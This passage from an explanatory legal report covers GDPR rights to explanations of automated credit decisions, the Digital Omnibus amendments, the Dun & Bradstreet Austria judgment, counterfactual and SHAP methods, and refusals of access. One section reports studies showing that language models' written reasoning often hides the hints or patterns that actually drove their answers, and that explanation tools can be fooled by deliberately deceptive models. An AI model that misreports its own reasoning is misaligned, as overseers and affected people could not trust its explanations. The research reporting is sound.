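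National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were divided over the bill. In March 2026 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to Article 22 seemed to have been dropped. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, brought them back in a weaker form. It restored the "right not to be subject". As Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, it also removed the loosened necessity test from the article, leaving it only in recital 38, a passage of the preamble. Recitals guide judges and authorities but are not binding.

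The recital would still matter. It says that a controller may let software decide even if a human could, and that a controller choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. That comparison doesn't include a human decision. The draft article, if read literally, suggests the opposite, because it requires the "processing" to be necessary for the contract, while the current GDPR requires the decision to be. A lender has to decide whether to grant a loan but doesn't always need software to do it. A court would have to reconcile the recital with the article.

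The governments took five more months to agree. They dropped a planned agreement in June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech trade association AAVIT. Ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October and settled on a position on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The text was revised further between May and October, so the May wording on Article 22 indicates the governments' position but may not be their final one.

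The European Parliament does not have its own text yet. Its committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the bill, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that, so the 2018 version of Article 22 still applies.

Barczentewicz calls the clarification of the necessity test the most useful part of the Article 22 proposal. His think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, broadly supported the Commission's GDPR reforms. He objects to moving the clarification into a recital because this leaves the real decision to the data protection authorities, and he blames their narrow readings for much of the problem. The May draft would also have the EDPB write guidelines on the criteria for decisions under Article 22.

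A good practical argument for this side is that a human could take almost any decision that software takes, if the controller hired enough staff and customers waited long enough. If that possibility ruled out necessity, the contract exception would be nearly useless. A human decision can also be more intrusive. A loan officer who reads sixty bank statements learns far more about the applicant's life than an automated count of her missed payments would reveal.

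The argument is weaker against the current test, however. According to Turki, that test depends on whether an equally effective human alternative exists, and a slow or much more expensive one might not qualify. The authorities already allow for this in their example of the employer with tens of thousands of applications. So the Commission's wording would change little for large banks, which could probably show necessity anyway. It would mostly help controllers that could use people without much difficulty but prefer not to.

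The opponents mainly object that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi (2026) argues in its position on the bill that this is a weaker structural safeguard. AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, makes the same objection in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities also defended the prohibition in principle in their joint opinion of February 2026, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises. The governments seem to have accepted the opponents' objection, at least in the May draft.

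They have only half succeeded on the necessity test. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's wording to past disputes, including one over Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if employees could have done the work. The study is a legal thought experiment by a trade union institute, so it can't show how a court would have ruled. But its reasoning follows from the wording, and much of it would also apply to recital 38.

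The refused applicant would have the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision under either version, because the safeguards attached to the contract exception remain. Under the present test, however, a small lender that could easily have an employee assess her application should do so from the start. The lender could instead let the software refuse her under the Commission's wording, and involve an employee only if she asked.

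## Explaining how a decision was reached

If the lender confirms that software alone refused the applicant, she still doesn't know why. How much the lender must tell her depends on a few phrases in the GDPR.

The clause on automated decisions in Article 15 also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which set out what controllers must tell people when they obtain data about them. Controllers must disclose that they make decisions covered by Article 22 and provide, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved". They must also describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

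None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, which is not binding and lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards against automated decisions. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include this right.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), two years before the GDPR applied. They wrote that the regulation would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought a controller should, at a minimum, be able to show how the input features relate to the prediction. For a loan, that would include which features matter most and whether belonging to a minority lowers the chance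 of approval. Goodman and Flaxman wrote mainly for computer scientists and said little about the legal basis for the right.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed that basis in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They separated a description of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision, and thought the GDPR required only the description. In the example, the lender would describe the system by saying that its software uses three features, income raises the score, missed payments lower it, and applicants need 0.5. It would explain the decision by saying why this applicant got 0.38.

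Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi make two main arguments. First, the European Parliament wanted to put the explanation in the binding Article 22, but the final text mentions it only in Recital 71, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to make it a duty. Second, under Articles 13 and 14, a controller usually informs people before it has decided anything about them, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, so the three authors argue that it should have the same meaning.

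Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that there is often no real difference between explaining a system and explaining its decision. Anyone who has the lender's formula and the applicant's three features can calculate 0.38 and see how it came about. Selbst and Powles also argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). By legibility they meant that people should be able to understand for themselves both how an algorithm works and how the controller uses it.

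The argument from drafting history was strong because lawmakers had considered a binding duty to explain decisions and left it out. The argument from timing was weaker because people usually make access requests after a decision, when the controller knows what its software did. Article 15 does not require the controller to disregard that knowledge when it answers.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more interested in whether the right would be useful. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which lawmakers rely on individuals who mostly lack the time and expertise to use the information they receive. They thought explanations of one person's case were more promising than descriptions of a whole model, but they had more hope for measures that don't depend on individuals, such as impact assessments and certification.

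### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025 and also cited as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian woman, known as CK, because she was insufficiently creditworthy according to an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

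CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. In October 2019 the court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. To explain how it calculated CK's score, the company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

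This decision became final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make Dun & Bradstreet comply. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new since the court's decision. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what to enforce.

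The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit standing, yet its actual assessment had made her look unable to pay €10 a month.

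The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for that person. The Court compared the language versions of "meaningful", some of which emphasise usefulness and others importance, and decided that these senses complement each other. It then relied on the purpose of the clause, which is to let people comment on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court also used recital 71, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had set aside as non-binding, to help interpret the binding text.

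Controllers must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's data to reach a result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The controller must explain this even when the system is complicated.

Sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step does not meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender's formula is short, and an applicant comfortable with algebra could work with it, but most applicants would need someone to explain what the numbers mean for their case.

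The Court said, as one example, that the Vienna court might accept information on how far a variation in the personal data "would have led to a different result". CK was refused despite her good reported score, and the Court pointed to two parts of Article 15 that address this conflict. Her right of access to her data lets her see the profile that the company actually sent to the operator. If that profile differs from the one the company showed her, the company must explain the difference as part of the logic involved.

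The Vienna court had asked whether people could demand an exhaustive explanation. The Court held that they are entitled only to the "relevant information", in a form they can understand. It did not address each item on the expert's list. It held that companies claiming a trade secret must take the claim to the authority or court, which must weigh it.

### What courts and authorities have asked for since

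The judgment left it to the Vienna court to apply the standard to CK. Other cases show more concretely what companies have to supply.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association within two weeks of the ruling. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the person's own case.

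Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the ruling to another person's 2018 complaint, which it had suspended to wait for the Court of Justice. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the court decided the case on 28 May 2025 and gave the credit agency four weeks to explain its scoring. The agency had claimed that it made no automated decisions and held no specific scores for this person, which would have made it hard for them to ask for an explanation. During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had given companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" rating of 2, which stood for very good creditworthiness.

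In a more detailed order of September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an electricity and gas supplier. A service company had applied to the supplier on a man's behalf. Within a minute, the supplier sent an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him over his credit standing. The supplier receives up to 10,000 applications a month, and the authority concluded that no human could have checked the file and written the message in that time. When the man asked for the logic involved, KSV1870 replied that its scores could "support" a decision, and the supplier only referred him to KSV1870's information.

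The authority gave both companies four weeks to give a better explanation. They had to disclose which of his data went into the score, the mathematical and statistical principles behind it, and how important each input was and how it affected the result. They also had to describe what the score could mean for a contract. The whole explanation had to be clear to an average person.

LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a German regional court judgment against a credit agency, also requires an understandable account of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this. The judgment goes further than *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer law blog post that concluded people still cannot get the weighting directly from the agency. The Court of Justice did not expressly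 require weights, so national courts may continue to disagree. But it is hard to see how a company could explain the effect of each input without giving at least a rough idea of its weight.

These orders help only people who can show that an automated decision was made about them. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their score was too low, but had not established that the company had refused this man anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the possibility of a refusal was not enough, because the right to an explanation requires a concrete automated decision with significant effects.

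The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15 could have supported a broader right to an explanation, since they seem to allow for explanations in other cases. Under the Austrian reading, people who suspect that a score has harmed them must first establish that a decision was made.

### Explaining a refusal by changing the data

The Court's suggestion about variations in the data resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have led to a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR didn't require explanations of particular decisions, but they thought controllers should offer them anyway. An applicant can understand "you would have got the loan with an income of 42,500" without knowing anything about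 the model, and the lender doesn't have to disclose the formula.

The method searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one as closely as possible but gets the desired score. It does this by choosing the values x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x stands for the real applicant's features and x′ for the imaginary applicant's. The model's score for the imaginary applicant is f(x′), and y′ is the target score, in this case 0.5. The first term is large when the imaginary applicant's score is far from 0.5. The second, d, measures how different the two applicants are. The number λ sets how much the first term counts, and the search raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

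Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had to define the distance d so that a change of one year could be compared with a change of one thousand in income. They suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on that feature. For income, the lender finds its customers' median income, calculates how far each customer's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences.

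The applicant's z is −0.5, and she needs a z of 0. Extra income closes the gap if it adds 0.5, which takes 12.5 thousand on top of her 30 (0.04 × 12.5 = 0.5). So does a longer stay at her address, which takes five years on top of her one (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). Two explanations are therefore exactly right:

- With an income of 42.5 thousand, she would have got the loan.
- With six years at her address, she would have got the loan.

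Which explanation she receives depends on other customers' data, even if her own data and the model stay the same. If the median absolute deviation among customers is 10 thousand for income and 3 years for time at their address, the distances are 1.25 and 1.67, and the method returns the income explanation. If the deviation for time at their address is 6 years instead, the second distance falls to 0.83 and the method returns the address explanation.

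Neither explanation reveals the false missed payment. A third would, by stating that with no missed payments she would have scored 0.57 and got the loan. But the formula is unlikely to select it, because the target is exactly 0.5 and a score of 0.57 is penalised for overshooting. If fractions were allowed, the result would be 0.375 missed payments, which makes no sense. Also, if more than half of the lender's customers have never missed a payment, the median and the median absolute deviation are both 0, so the distance calculation divides by zero. A programmer has to replace the zero with another number, and the smaller that number is, the less likely the explanation is to include missed payments.

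Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended giving people several counterfactuals, since one may not be enough. That would help here, provided the lender accepted any score of at least 0.5 and did not filter out the missed payment. It might well do so, because many designers of these tools want to suggest only changes that people can make, and customers can't undo a missed payment. This filter makes sense for recourse, where the applicant accepts the refusal as correct and wants to do better next time. It doesn't suit someone whose file contains an error, because advice to earn another 12.5 thousand assumes that the file is right.

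Several counterfactuals also reveal more of the model than one does. From the two above, the applicant can work out that this lender gives one year at an address the same weight as 2.5 thousand of income (12.5 ÷ 5). With the third, she can tell that a missed payment is equivalent to at least 12.5 thousand of income, but she can't calculate its exact weight.

### Dividing up the score

Another approach, feature attribution, shows how much each feature contributed to the result. Many attribution tools use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, adapted it to machine learning and introduced SHAP, a widely used tool.

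The idea is to start with a comparison applicant and replace that person's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how the score changes at each step. The order can affect the size of each change, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the results. For feature i among n features, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is a set of features that have already been replaced, |S| is the number of features in it, and v is the score at that point. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

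Suppose the comparison applicant earns 40 thousand, has never missed a payment and has lived at the same address for six years. That person scores 0.77, which is 0.39 above the real applicant's 0.38. There are six orders in which to replace three features. Replacing the missed payments first lowers the score by 0.17, and this happens in two of the six orders. If either income or years comes before it, the drop is 0.19. In the remaining two orders it comes last and the drop is 0.20. The average is 0.19. The same calculation for the other features gives this result:

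| Feature | Comparison applicant | Real applicant | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −0.19 |
| Years at address | 6 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 30 | −0.09 |
| Total | | | −0.39 |

This explanation is more useful to the applicant than either exact counterfactual, because the false entry comes first in the table. Someone who has always paid on time would notice it at once.

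But the ranking depends on who the applicant is compared with. Against someone who earns 60 thousand, with the other features unchanged, income would account for −0.25 and the missed payment for only −0.16. A lender that wanted to draw attention away from its payment data could compare applicants with high earners and still give only correct numbers. A lender that gives this kind of explanation should therefore say who the comparison person is.

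Three features form 8 possible sets, but 20 form more than a million, so for larger models the software usually estimates the values from a sample. Attribution also does not show what would have changed the outcome, so the applicant could not tell from the table alone that correcting the missed payment would be enough.

### Do the explanations hold up?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects how the model reached its result. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard, Emily Jia and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest controller can fool two popular tools for estimating which features influenced a decision. Both tools test a model on many artificial variations of a person's data. Slack and colleagues built models that decided by race on real people's data but switched to a harmless feature when the input looked artificial. The tools then often reported the harmless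 feature as the main influence, although SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. A controller's explanation therefore can't prove that its model is fair, but because this attack was deliberate, it doesn't show how often explanations are unfaithful by accident.

Explanations should also be stable, so that similar people with similar results receive similar explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Sameer Singh trained models for which a tiny change in someone's data made the search return a very different counterfactual. They could use this to give one group much easier ways to get approved while the model still looked fair in an ordinary check. The methods they tested included the search by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

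Explanation tools can disagree even when the people using them are honest. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han, Alex Gu and colleagues compared common attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that the methods often ranked the features of the same prediction differently. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had come across such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them. Anyone can check an explanation of a simple formula like the lender's by hand, but with a more complex model, the controller could choose whichever explanation it preferred.

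The evidence on whether counterfactual explanations help lay people is mixed. In *Features of Explainability*, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no better than those who saw ordinary causal explanations ("because…"). They still trusted the counterfactuals more and were more satisfied with them, so controllers could easily mistake satisfaction for understanding.

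Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein, Jake Hofman and colleagues tested a problem closer to the applicant's in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants used a model to estimate the prices of flats. Those who saw a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them. A loan applicant knows her own payment history much better than these participants knew the flats, so she might do better. But the result is a good reason to show her the data along with the explanation, rather than rely on the explanation alone to expose an error.

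Language models raise the problem in a new form because they can write a fluent explanation of any decision, including their own. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

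In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne, Ryan Othniel Kearns, Yushi Yang and colleagues tested the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. They asked language models to make a prediction and then to change the input so that they would have predicted something else. The models usually managed this, but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually changed too little, and the prediction stayed the same. In the lender example, the first mistake would be like telling the applicant that she needs an income of 90 thousand, and the second like telling her that 35 thousand would be enough, when the software would still refuse her.

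These models are older than those lenders can use today, and newer ones may do better. Either way, a lender can run the changed data through its software before it sends the explanation, and an applicant or supervisory authority can ask whether it did. The same check works where a language model makes the decision, but the lender should repeat it because the model may not give the same answer every time.

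### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The current rules are in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The duty applies whether a loan officer or an automated system refuses the application.

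A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B says giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

The commentary accepts more than one way of selecting the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Both methods are simple forms of feature attribution, and their results also depend on the comparison group. If the comparison applicant from the table above represented the average, the applicant would be 0.8 short on missed payments, 0.5 on years at her address and 0.4 on income, so her letter would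 list late payments, length of residence and income, in that order.

The American applicant would therefore learn of the supposed missed payment without making an access request. If the entry came from a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also entitle her to the agency's name, a free copy of the report and a chance to dispute it. But the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor worked against someone, so the lender wouldn't have to tell her how much the payment counted, or that she would have got the loan without it.

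In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. In its view, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret.

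### New European rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation even when software did not make the decision alone. One is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in the act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, though systems for detecting fraud are excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

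She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide them, so she would ask the lender, not the agency or the software company. The right could cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs a score together with other evidence, which may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

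Most of the AI Act's provisions, including Article 86, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the Council adopted amendments to the act on 29 June, and they came into force on 27 July. The amendments postpone the main rules for the high-risk systems on the list, including those for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027.

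It is unclear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. The amendments postpone the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so its own date appears to remain 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could answer that the article refers directly to the list, which already exists. Until a court settles this, she can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from 2 December 2027.

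Borrowers may not need to wait, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The right should extend to a refusal by an employee who used a score, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. CK could not have used this right for her phone contract unless the contract included credit, and it would not help a job applicant, for whom Article 86 matters more.

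## When access is refused: reasons, limits and appeals

The lender may refuse the access request or answer only part of it. Under paragraph 13(c) of the OECD guidelines, people can then ask for reasons and challenge the refusal. Article 12(4) of the GDPR requires the lender to give its reasons even if the applicant doesn't ask for them. It must do so without delay, and at the latest one month after receiving the request. It must also tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

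The EDPB expects the reasons for a refusal to refer to the concrete circumstances, so that people can decide whether to take action. A lender that wrote "we cannot share this for reasons of confidentiality" would fall short. It could instead write that it had removed two pages of a credit agency's report because they describe loans to the applicant's former partner. The duty to give reasons also covers partial refusals, where it is especially useful because an applicant who receives thirty pages may not notice that two are missing.

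Each ground for refusing access has its own test, and a loan applicant can't show that a lender applied a test wrongly unless she knows which one it used. If she can't challenge the refusal, the lender can keep withholding her payment history, and she can't find a false entry in it or have it corrected.

The EU Court of Justice similarly linked reasons to remedies in *Comdribus*, a French police case of March 2026. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026), a climate protester in Paris had refused to let the police take his fingerprints and photograph. The Court held that the police must explain in each case why they strictly need such data, because people need those reasons to challenge the decision in court. A short explanation is enough if it is clear, but a later court review can't make up for a missing one. The judgment rests on a separate directive on police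 data, so it supports a strict reading of Article 12(4) only by analogy.

### Complaints and lawsuits

A complaint to the supervisory authority is free, and the authority can fine the lender and order it to answer. The applicant can also sue the lender. In January 2023 the EU Court held that people may use both routes at the same time and independently of each other. The case concerned a Hungarian shareholder who had asked questions at a company meeting and wanted the recording. The company gave him only the passages in which he spoke. The authority rejected his complaint, but a civil court found that the company had infringed his right of access.

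Ireland's Data Protection Commission consistently reports that access requests generate most of the complaints and queries it receives, according to the National Law Review. A person can take a data protection authority to court if it does not handle their complaint, or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months.

In March 2026 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, considered what counts as news of progress under a similar rule for complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) about EU institutions. The EDPS had told a complainant his case number, that it had lost and then found his complaint, and that it would process it. According to the CJEU's summary of the order, none of this was genuine progress, so the law treated the complaint as rejected and he could sue. He gained little, because the EDPS had meanwhile issued a formal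 decision that replaced the implied rejection he was challenging.

### Trade secrets

A lender that gives an applicant their data may still want to keep its formula secret. The GDPR allows this to some extent, because the right to a copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63 gives trade secrets as an example, but under the same recital a controller should not refuse all information.

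EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lender's four weights could meet these conditions, since the lender paid for the work behind them and a rival could copy them in a minute. The applicant's payment history is much less likely to qualify, because its value to the lender doesn't depend on hiding it from her.

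In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, the EU Court considered an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that a member state can't fix the result in advance like this, because the GDPR requires someone to weigh the interests in each case. If a company believes that the information it owes a person contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

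This stops a company from settling the matter just by invoking a trade secret. But a lender may well wait for a complaint before it sends anything to the authority, so the applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal in order to start the procedure.

She also has to rely on the authority to check her score. Suppose the lender gives the authority its weights and threshold, and the authority decides that she should receive only a description of how the scoring works. An official can put her three features into the formula, get 0.38 and confirm that the lender calculated correctly. But the official doesn't know that she paid on time, and she can't see that the lender counted a missed payment. She can find the mistake only if she also receives her own data, so the authority has good reason to insist that the lender provide it, whatever it decides about the formula.

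She still can't make other objections. She can't tell whether the formula the authority saw is the one that scored her, and she can't argue that a missed payment should not cancel out 20,000 of income if nobody tells her that it does. She can appeal to a court if she thinks the authority struck the wrong balance, but she has to do so without having seen the material in dispute.

The EDPB's guidelines give the example of a gaming platform that blocks a player for cheating. If he asks for his data and the reasons for the block, the platform should give him the information that led to it, such as the date and time of the cheating and any forbidden software detected, so that he can check its accuracy. The platform may withhold the technical workings of its detection software, because he could use them to avoid detection in future. A lender has a weaker case for withholding how it scores applicants.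 An applicant who learns that punctual payments raise her score can't fake a payment history, though she might be tempted to overstate how long she has lived at her address.

### Other people's data

Files about one person usually mention others. The EDPB does not accept a general concern about those people's privacy as a reason to withhold a document. The controller has to assess whether disclosure would harm someone in the specific case, weigh that harm against the requester's interest, and look for a way to respect the rights of both. Usually this means blacking out part of the document and sending the rest.

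Some redactions are straightforward. If a page of the credit agency's report lists the applicant's loans next to her former partner's, the lender can black out his lines. Redacting staff names is usually straightforward too. In June 2023 the EU Court ruled on a Finnish bank's log of the employees who had looked up a customer's data. The customer was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not who they were, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took the employees' rights into account.

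Deciding what to disclose is harder when one sentence concerns two people. Suppose a note in the file records that the applicant's landlord told the lender she often pays her rent late. The note is data about her, because it describes her conduct, and about him, because it reveals what he said. Blacking out the whole note would hide an allegation that may have counted against her. If the lender removes only the landlord's name, she can read the allegation but may struggle to rebut it, and Article 15 normally entitles her to learn the source. The lender has to weigh her interest in answering the claim against his interest in staying unnamed. The outcome might depend on whether he spoke in confidence and what he risks if she finds out.

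The lender's reasons for refusing access should also cover any redactions, because the customer can't see what was removed. A short label such as "another customer's loans" lets her judge whether a redaction is plausible without revealing the removed details.

### Requests made in bad faith

Under Article 12(5), a controller may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the controller can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The EDPB sees little scope for treating an access request as unfounded, because the right has so few conditions. The article gives repetition as an example of excess, but lawyers disagreed about whether a person's first request to a company could also be excessive.

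The EU Court ruled on 19 March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler*, a dispute between a family-run German optician and an Austrian resident known as TC. TC subscribed to the optician's newsletter in March 2023 and made an access request 13 days later. The company refused it within a month, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The company had read reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters about TC, and believed that he routinely signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. TC replied that his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal. The optician then asked the local court in Arnsberg to declare that it owed him nothing.

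In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU held that even a first access request can be excessive if the controller shows that the person made it with an "abusive intention". The person must have formally met the conditions for access without wanting to learn about the processing or check that it was lawful. For example, they may have wanted to artificially create the conditions for obtaining an advantage, such as compensation.

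The controller must prove the intention from all the circumstances. The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) lists some relevant ones: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how much time passed before the request, and how they behaved. Public reports that someone has sent many companies a request followed by a claim can also count, if other evidence supports them. The Court left the Arnsberg court to apply this to TC.

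The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Brillen Rottler*, finds the judgment less restrictive in tone than the opinion of the Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, who would have let controllers treat a first request as excessive only "in exceptional circumstances". But the Court still read the exception for excessive requests narrowly, and controllers can rely on it only exceptionally, according to the CJEU's summary of the case.

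This test is unlikely to block the loan applicant's request. She had to provide her data to apply for the loan, she asked for them after the lender turned her down, and she wants to know whether they are right. The same would probably be true if she planned to sue, because someone looking for evidence can still want to know what the file contains, unlike someone who hopes the request will be refused. In its October 2023 ruling on the purpose of requests, the Court sided with a patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected the dentist of mistakes.

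*Brillen Rottler* also settled that people can claim damages when a controller infringes the right of access, even if it did not misuse the data. The damage can be non-material, such as losing control over one's data or not knowing whether a company uses them. But claimants have to show that they suffered it, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause. That could defeat a claim by someone who handed over his data to provoke a refusal.

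The applicant would have difficulty showing how the refusal of access harmed her. Being denied access can't have caused the lender to turn down her loan, since that happened earlier. She would have a better claim if another bank rejected her during the months when she could not find and correct the false entry.

### The proposed change to Article 12(5)

The European Commission had already proposed a rule on such requests in the Digital Omnibus, the bill that would also amend Article 22. Its version of Article 12(5) would let a controller refuse or charge for an access request if the person abused their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*.

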